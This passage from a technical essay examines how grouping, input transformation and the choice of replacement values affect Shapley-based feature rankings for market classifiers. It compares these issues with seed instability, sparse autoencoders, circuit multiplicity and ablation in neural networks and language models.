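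The clusters can also be misleading. Man and Chan label one S&P 500 cluster "Fundamental" and the other "Technical". The term spread (the long-term government bond yield minus the Treasury bill rate) is in the technical cluster, but both rates are in the fundamental one. Shuffling the fundamental cluster therefore leaves the difference between the two rates available to the model.

### Group Shapley and Owen values

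A Shapley calculation can also treat a group of features as one player. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas proposed this in 2021 and called it groupShapley. In the earlier example where two vendors supplied the same return, conditional Shapley values gave 0.033 to each copy and 0.033 to volatility. If the two copies form one player, the return gets 0.07 and volatility gets 0.03, as before the duplication.

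Owen values also divide the group's credit among its members. They average over only orders in which the members of a group enter consecutively. In the example, each copy of the return gets 0.035 and volatility keeps 0.03. Duplicating a feature therefore no longer changes the credit of features outside its group, but the equal split doesn't show which copy the model uses.

Grouping also makes exact calculation easier, because the 28 features of *A Frequency-Controlled Comparison* have about 268 million subsets, while seven groups have only 128. With TreeSHAP, an analyst can add up the signed interventional values in each group. The sum equals the group Shapley value unless the model has interactions among three or more features, which trees of depth three or more can contain.

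A group's total can hide large effects that nearly cancel, like those of today's open and yesterday's close in the earlier example. An analyst should therefore keep the individual values for questions about faulty data.

### How the choice of groups changes the ranking

A hypothetical linear model gives a weight of 1 to each of four standardized returns, over 5, 10, 20 and 40 days, and 1.5 to order-book imbalance, which is independent of them. Each return has a correlation of 0.71 with the next longer one. A clustering rule with a correlation threshold of 0.75 leaves all four returns separate. A rule that requires every pair in a group to have a correlation above 0.7 can put the 5-day and 10-day returns in one group and the 20-day and 40-day returns in another. A rule that requires each feature to have a correlation above 0.7 with only one other member puts all four in one group.

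| Groups of returns | Importance of each group | Importance of imbalance | Rank of imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate returns | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1 |
| Two pairs | 1.47 | 1.20 | 3 |
| One group of four | 2.64 | 1.20 | 2 |

The model and the data are identical in all three rows. Analysts also choose how to prepare the correlation matrix before clustering. An article on the trading software site MQL5 recommends two ways of cleaning it, one that reduces random noise and one that removes the component all the features share. Analysts who prepare the matrix differently can get different clusters and rankings.

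Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, tested the effect of grouping on time-series models. Their method groups variables by how strongly they depend on each other, including nonlinearly. It then splits each group's history into segments wherever the distribution of the data changes, and calculates a Shapley value for each segment of each group. For a neural network that predicts the next day's S&P 500 return from 11 variables over 20 days, this reduces 220 inputs to about 12 segments.

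The explanations were tested by replacing the most important inputs with averages and measuring how much the error increased. Compared with no grouping, the total increase was 44% larger with the proposed groups, 8% larger with groups based on ordinary correlation, and 25% smaller with random groups, so poorly chosen groups can make the explanations worse than no grouping does.

Even the best-scoring groups look odd, because they put the day's opening, lowest and closing prices together but leave its highest price in a group of its own. When the method replaces the three grouped prices with averages and keeps the real high, it can create days on which the lowest price is above the highest. The test also favors explanations that work well with this kind of replacement, whether or not the resulting inputs could occur in a market.

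The method takes about 1.2 seconds per prediction on the S&P 500 data, or 20 minutes for 1,000 days. It chooses the periods separately for each prediction, so the players change from day to day, which complicates a global ranking. Kim and Park checked that explanations stayed similar when they changed the background data, but didn't test whether retraining the model changed the explanations.

### Changing the inputs

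Grouping leaves the overlapping inputs in the model, but an analyst can also remove the overlap before training, for example by replacing today's open and yesterday's close with the gap between them. In the earlier model of the overnight move, this turns two importances of about 8 into one of 0.36.

For overlapping returns, let $A$ be the return over the last five days and $B$ the return over the five days before that. The 5-day return is then $A$, and the 10-day return is $A+B$. Suppose daily returns are independent with a standard deviation of 1%, and a classifier's log-odds are

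$$F = 0.2R_5 - 0.1R_{10} = 0.2A - 0.1(A+B) = 0.1A - 0.1B,$$

with returns in percent. The interventional importances are about 0.36 for the 5-day return and 0.25 for the 10-day return. With the new inputs, they are 0.18 for each five-day period.

The new version makes it easier to see that the model compares the latest five days with the previous five. In the original version, the 5-day return ranks first, and the negative weight on the 10-day return might be misread as a bet against ten-day trends. Interventional and conditional values also agree for the new inputs, because $A$ and $B$ are independent.

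Removing the overlap doesn't guarantee a stable ranking. The two periods are equally important in this example, so small changes in training could still reverse their order. Other features, such as volatility in successive weeks, remain correlated even without overlap.

New inputs can also reduce accuracy. A linear model loses no accuracy, because it can reproduce the old inputs exactly. A decision tree can use one split to test whether the 10-day return is above 5%, but it needs many splits on $A$ and $B$ to approximate the same rule. Replacing price levels with differences can discard useful information, such as how far the price is below its record high. The analyst should therefore compare the old and new models on later data.

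An analyst who can't retrain the model can still explain it in terms of the new inputs, $A$ and $B$, by writing a short function that calculates the 5-day and 10-day returns from them and passes those returns to the existing classifier. Any Shapley method that needs only the model's outputs can explain this combined function. Every query then contains returns consistent with each other, although the calculation is slower than TreeSHAP.

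### A procedure for one trained classifier

Someone with a single trained direction classifier can use these methods in the following order:

1. Does the classifier predict anything? Compare its accuracy on later data with simple rules and with models retrained on shuffled labels. If it does no better, its ranking is not evidence about the market.
2. Which inputs move this model's output? Calculate interventional Shapley values for the deployed model, and record the background data and whether the output is a probability or log-odds. Choose groups in advance from the formulas for the features, and report the group totals beside the individual values.
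3. What would happen if one data feed failed? Put a realistic error into that input, leave the others unchanged and run the model again.
4. Would a retrained model rank the features in the same order? Retrain about 25 times with the production settings, using new seeds and resampled blocks of days. Count how many models reverse each important pair. If the true rate is 31%, the estimate from 25 models has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so this can identify clearly unstable pairs but not measure their flip rates precisely.
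5. Can the firm stop paying for an input? Retrain without it and compare the two models on the same later days. Then remove its close substitutes as well, to find out whether they had been making up for its absence.
6. Does the input carry information about the market? Test the relationship in other periods or assets with a model simple enough to write down, as Naviglio and Lillo did with their formula for stock trades.

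## Evidence from neural networks and language models

A direction classifier has a short list of named inputs, whereas a language model takes text of any length and has millions or billions of parameters. Researchers therefore often explain a language model's internal parts as well as its inputs. Some faults of feature rankings for market classifiers recur in neural networks in exactly the same form, while others have only a rough counterpart.

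### Retraining small neural networks

The most direct evidence comes from the breast cancer data that Caraker and colleagues also used for XGBoost. They trained 20 small neural networks and ranked the 30 features by Shapley values. Of the 435 feature pairs, 380 (87%) had a flip rate above 10%, where the flip rate is apparently the share of networks that put a pair in its less common order. The average flip rate was 28%. Random rankings would have given about 41%, so the networks' rankings still had much of their order in common.

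The test used Kernel SHAP, which relied on a random sample of background rows. To measure the noise from this sampling, the researchers explained one fixed network 20 times with different samples. With 50 background rows, 11% of pairs crossed the threshold, and with 200 rows, 4% did, so explainer noise accounts for little of the 87%.

It is less clear how much of the instability comes from the networks' random starting weights. The researchers note that each seed in their experiments also changes the train-test split, which added to the instability they measured in XGBoost. Correlation between features doesn't fully explain the networks' extra instability either. Two measures of tumor size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the ranking in 40% of the networks, but they did so roughly as often in XGBoost models, so the extra instability must come mainly from other pairs of features.

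Even so, this is the same fault as in market classifiers. The explanation method is the same, the inputs have fixed names, and retraining changes how they rank in importance.

### Word rankings in DistilBERT

The evidence for language models is weaker. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They ranked the words in ten test sentences by attention, the weight that the model's layers give to one word when processing another. Among pairs of adjacent words, 14.5% were unstable. The average rank correlation for whole sentences was 0.956.

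The flip rates here appear to count pairs of models, because one reached 60%, which would be impossible if they counted individual models. If one of the five models disagrees with the rest, 4 of the 10 comparisons differ, so the lowest flip rate above zero is 40%. Any disagreement among the five models therefore puts a pair of words above the 10% threshold, as happened with "not" and "bad".

After three passes through the training data, 14.5% of pairs were unstable, the same share as after one pass. The researchers conclude that correlated attention patterns cause the instability. But the test covered only about 60 pairs, eight or nine of which were unstable, so the matching percentages are weak evidence of a cause. Comparing adjacent words with unrelated words in the same sentences would be a better test.

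When the researchers added random noise to the model's attention weights instead of fine-tuning it, 88% of pairs were unstable. They interpret this figure as the instability of the full Rashomon set. But random noise can damage a model, and a damaged model doesn't belong to that set.

Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that attention weights are not Shapley values and call these results preliminary. A word can receive a lot of attention without much affecting the classification. The DistilBERT result is therefore only analogous to unstable Shapley rankings.

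### Sparse autoencoders with different seeds

Researchers often explain language models with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations (the numbers passed between its layers) from a few directions in a long learned list. They call each direction a "latent" or a "feature", but these features are not inputs like the 10-day return. Researchers hope each latent corresponds to a concept people can recognize.

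Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. Latents have no fixed names, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair each latent in one autoencoder with exactly one in the other, maximizing the average similarity. They did this separately for the encoder, which detects a latent, and the decoder, which adds it to the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times and a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

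By this measure, two autoencoders trained on Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their latents, with about 32,000 latents each. Autoencoders with about 131,000 latents each, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia 160M, about 35% of an average autoencoder's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were still meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted fairly well where it would be active. Its nearest partner in the other autoencoder responded to fragments of words, often in foreign languages. A language model may therefore represent a concept even if an autoencoder has no latent for it.

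The overlap rose with longer training and fell as the number of latents increased. Autoencoders with an older design, which penalizes the total strength of the active latents, had more overlap than the newer type, which allows only a fixed number of latents to be active. Earlier studies of small autoencoders with the older design found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

In this experiment, the language model stays the same and only the explainer changes, so it is more like rerunning Kernel SHAP with new background rows than retraining a market classifier. However, the result changes much more than it does with new background rows.

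Correlation can create a similar ambiguity here. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together. Suppose two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1 and always appear together with strength 1. An autoencoder can use two latents with a total strength of 2, or one combined latent with a strength of $\sqrt2$, about 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but a penalty on total strength favors the combined latent, even if the model uses the concepts separately. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima in autoencoder training. They don't test whether concepts that occur together cause these differences, so the link to correlated market inputs is an analogy.

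### Several circuits for one behavior

Another way to explain a network is to find a circuit, a small part of it that can reproduce a behavior without the rest. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests for a circuit single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit.

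One study found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. Each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates, such as AND and OR, in an average of about 536 consistent ways. In larger networks with up to five neurons per hidden layer, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but no network had just one circuit with one reading.

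The count of 85 overstates the number of separate mechanisms, because a circuit and a larger circuit containing it count as two. The many interpretations of a single circuit are harder to dismiss. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that they studied toy networks and that several explanations may be acceptable if each predicts what the network will do. They also argue that choosing the smallest circuit would be arbitrary when a very different one has only one more neuron.

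*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits that overlap very little. The argument relies on the huge number of possible circuits. As a simplified example, suppose 20 connections each add something to the score of the right answer, for a total of 10. These connections have more than a million subsets, so if we divide the range from 0 to 10 into 1,000 equal intervals, each interval contains over 1,000 subsets on average. Many different subsets therefore give almost the same score, and the prediction stays the same if the right answer leads by enough. The theorem shows that such circuits exist, but not how often researchers will find them.

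In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word that had followed the same sequence earlier in the prompt. The researchers used common words to extract some circuits and rarer words for others. In the largest model, two circuits extracted from words of similar frequency shared only 38.5% of their combined connections.

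The circuits nevertheless seemed to do the same job. Connections found only in one frequency range's circuits improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on their own range. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The extraction method removes connections one at a time, so small differences in the data can determine which of two redundant connections it keeps. Similarly, small differences in the data can determine whether a boosted tree splits on the 10-day or the 12-day return.

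*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026, distinct from the similarly named SHAP study by Hwang and colleagues) found that its alternative circuits were not interchangeable. It varied seven analysis choices, including the random seed, while Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly varied word frequency. The two results are compatible if some choices only affect which redundant connections the method keeps, while others change what the circuit computes. Researchers therefore can't tell from low overlap alone whether two circuits work differently.

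Some circuits may also be unique by a stricter standard. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) searched all 144 attention heads, the units that move information between words, in GPT-2 small and in comparison models trained from different seeds. In each comparison model, exactly one pair of heads was sufficient for the task, so the smallest circuit was unique. GPT-2 small needed three heads, although its accuracy was nearly the same.

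These studies show that one fixed model can have several circuits that pass the usual tests of validity. The comparison with Shapley values is loose, because a model has exactly one set of Shapley values once an analyst has chosen how to fill in missing inputs.

### Zeros, averages and borrowed values

To find out what an internal component does, researchers replace its activation and observe how the output changes. This is called ablation, and as with a missing market feature, they have to choose a replacement value. The rough correspondence is as follows:

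| Replacement | Closest choice for a market feature |
|---|---|
| Zero, or deleted words | A fixed reference value, such as a return of zero |
| Average over other inputs | The feature's mean |
| Value from another input ("resampling") | A value drawn independently, as in interventional Shapley values |
| Value that fits the rest of the input | A plausible value, as in conditional Shapley values |

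Ablation is analogous to computing a Shapley value, but it usually removes one component or group from the complete model, while a Shapley value averages the effect of removing a feature from many combinations.

The choice of replacement value is well known to matter. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave a small language model ten questions about capital cities, each with two possible answers. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the lead hardly changed.

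The reason is that the neurons' activations were nearly the same for every question. A typical activation had a magnitude of 2.53 and differed from its average by only 0.12, so zero is far outside the normal range. In a linear model, the effect of replacing an activation is proportional to the size of the change, so replacing it with its average would have only about 5% of the effect of replacing it with zero. The neurons supply a constant signal that the model depends on, but there is no evidence that they carry information about Paris or any other answer.

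Bayat Makou and colleagues also got different results with different replacement values. When they used resampling, the connections specific to one frequency range helped that range slightly more than the others, and the advantage was statistically significant. It was not significant when they used averages. It almost disappeared when they used zeros, but zeros also reduced the larger models' accuracy to near chance, which left little room to detect a difference. Their resampling used prompts that kept most of the original words, so the resampled values probably fit the rest of the input better than values from random prompts would.

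Even values copied from another input can disrupt a model in unintended ways. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first step ("France") into the full question usually made the model rank France above Paris. But copying activations from an unrelated two-step question also typically reduced the right answer's lead by 85% to 92%. Part of the original effect therefore came from general disruption rather than from information about France.

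### Shapley values for financial text

In *Shapley in Context*, Chen and Guo (2026) apply Shapley values directly to the inputs of language models. They compare the original text with a baseline in which neutral words or blanks replace the parts they want to explain.

In one example, a model classifies a company described as "a leading AI lending marketplace" and gives the technology sector a probability of 0.56. Without "AI" the probability is 0.05, without "lending" it is 0.82, and without either it is 0.24. Adding "AI" raises the probability by 0.58 if it is added before "lending" and by 0.51 if it is added after, so its Shapley value is about 0.55. The value for "lending" is about −0.22.

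Deleting these words leaves ordinary sentences, but other baselines are less natural. The baseline for a hedge fund was "A firm that applies service to its operations." Few companies would describe themselves this way, so the explanation depends partly on how the model handles odd text. Interventional calculations have the same problem when they pair today's opening price with a closing price from another decade.

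Chen and Guo's main experiment used annual company reports, which list the risks a company faces under several headings. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to rate the overall risk from 0 to 10 and treated each heading as one input. Silicon Valley Bank's 2022 report had six headings, so they needed ratings for 64 combinations. They repeated the calculation 30 times because the model's answers can vary, and measured how far each heading's rank was from its rank by average attribution:

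| Heading, Silicon Valley Bank | Average attribution | Average rank difference |
|---|---|---|
| Credit | 4.04 | 0.00 |
| Market and liquidity | 2.75 | 0.00 |
| Operational | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Legal, compliance and regulatory | 1.01 | 0.67 |
| Strategic, reputational and other | 0.96 | 1.03 |
| General | 0.22 | 0.00 |

The first, second and last places never changed. The three headings with attributions near 1 changed places so often that their order was essentially random. If each of these headings were equally likely to take any of the three places, the expected differences in place would be 1, 0.67 and 1, almost exactly what Chen and Guo found.

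For Wells Fargo, the top three attributions were 2.32, 2.16 and 2.11. The average rank difference for the top heading was 0.50, so it lost first place in a quarter to half of the runs. Chen and Guo consider such changes acceptable when the attributions are close, which is reasonable if readers see the values as well as the ranking.

Unlike the breast cancer experiment, this one repeated the explanation of a single model without retraining it. It shows that rankings of similar inputs can change between runs even when the calculation includes every combination of headings. It doesn't show what would happen with a new version of the model.

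Chen and Guo also support their explanations by noting that credit and liquidity risks ranked highest for a bank that collapsed in March 2023. This is weak evidence because OpenAI trained ChatGPT 5.2 after the collapse, so the model may have recognized the bank. In another check, removing the highest-ranked headings changed the rating more than removing the lowest-ranked ones. This result supports the ranking as a description of the model but doesn't test whether the model judges risk correctly.

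The rating scale could also hide cases where one heading can substitute for another. Both banks received an average rating of 10, the maximum. If either of two headings were enough for a rating of 10, each would have a Shapley value of 5, but removing just one would not change the rating.

For the shoe company Crocs, the baseline was the previous year's report instead of an empty text. The section on the economy received a value of −0.70, mainly because risks from the pandemic had fallen since 2020. The negative value reflects a change in risk and doesn't mean that the section made the company look safe.

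### Compensation inside a running model

A market classifier usually needs retraining before it can replace a missing feature with a close substitute, but language models can compensate without retraining. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 prompts, each a factual statement to complete. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output from other prompts, then measured each later layer's contribution to the score of the model's preferred next word.

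Later layers often compensated for the ablation. In some cases, another attention layer contributed more than before. Some late layers that normally reduce the preferred word's score also reduced it less. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect.

Compensation makes it harder to say how important a layer is. Suppose a layer adds 1 point to a score, and a backup layer adds nothing unless the first is missing, in which case it adds 0.7. Different methods then give different answers:

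| Measure | Main layer | Backup layer |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution in the normal run | 1.00 | 0 |
| Loss when removed alone | 0.30 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 0.65 | 0.35 |

An ablation test that removes one layer at a time would underestimate what the main layer does in normal use and miss the backup layer entirely. Removing both would show the full 1-point loss, just as removing both vendors' returns showed the value of momentum.

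More recent work shows that layers also counteract each other when nothing has been removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to a model's internal state. In five of seven model families, adjacent layers tended to push in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This pattern developed during training. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution also changed the next layer's correction.

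This partly resembles the large opposite credits for today's open and yesterday's close, but the cancellation is much weaker overall. If two contributions have equal length and a cosine similarity of −0.2, their sum is only about 11% shorter than if they were perpendicular. In some directions, though, Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer fully reversed the previous layer's contribution. A latent found after one layer may therefore describe something that the next layer removes.

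Yavuz found another form of redundancy. In 17 of the 28 two-step questions for which changing all 12 neurons reversed the model's preference, two groups with no neurons in common could each reverse it alone. If several neurons push toward the same answer, different combinations can be enough to change the preference, even if neither group compensates for the other. Changing several neurons together usually had slightly less effect than the sum of their separate effects, whereas removing two substitutes together has more. Yavuz chose half of the neurons for their strong individual effects, so the sample is less likely to include neurons with good backups.

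Compensation inside a language model is well demonstrated, but it occurs within a single run of a fixed model, so it is only an analogy for substitution between market features.

### How these models differ from market classifiers

McGrath and colleagues point out that studying causes inside a neural network presents almost the opposite problem from most causal research. Researchers know every parameter and can make as many changes as they like, but individual parameters have no obvious meaning. In market data, a 5-day return has a clear meaning, but nobody can rerun last week with a different return to see how the price would change.

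This contrast is between models and markets, since an analyst can also change any input or split in a boosted tree model and run it again. Market studies are harder to verify mainly because they often use an explanation of the model to draw conclusions about the market. A researcher who only wants to know what a language model does can test the explanation on the model itself, although extreme changes can still create activations that never occur in normal use.

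A deployed language model is fixed, so disagreement between retrained models doesn't make an explanation of it wrong. The same is true of a direction classifier until it is retrained, which in a walk-forward procedure may be the next day. But autoencoders and circuit analyses can give different results even when researchers apply them twice to the same model.

Researchers can also train a model to have a known mechanism and check whether their methods find it, much like the planted-signal tests for feature rankings. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small language models to either copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorized answer, depending on a cue. In six models, direct ablations first confirmed that the two behaviors relied on different components. The circuit method then correctly found differences in both structure and function.

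That success makes it more believable that the circuits for common and rare words do the same job, since the method can detect separate mechanisms. But copying and memorization are very different, and these test models were small. In the Pythia models, the test could reliably detect only accuracy differences of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so it could have missed a smaller specialization.
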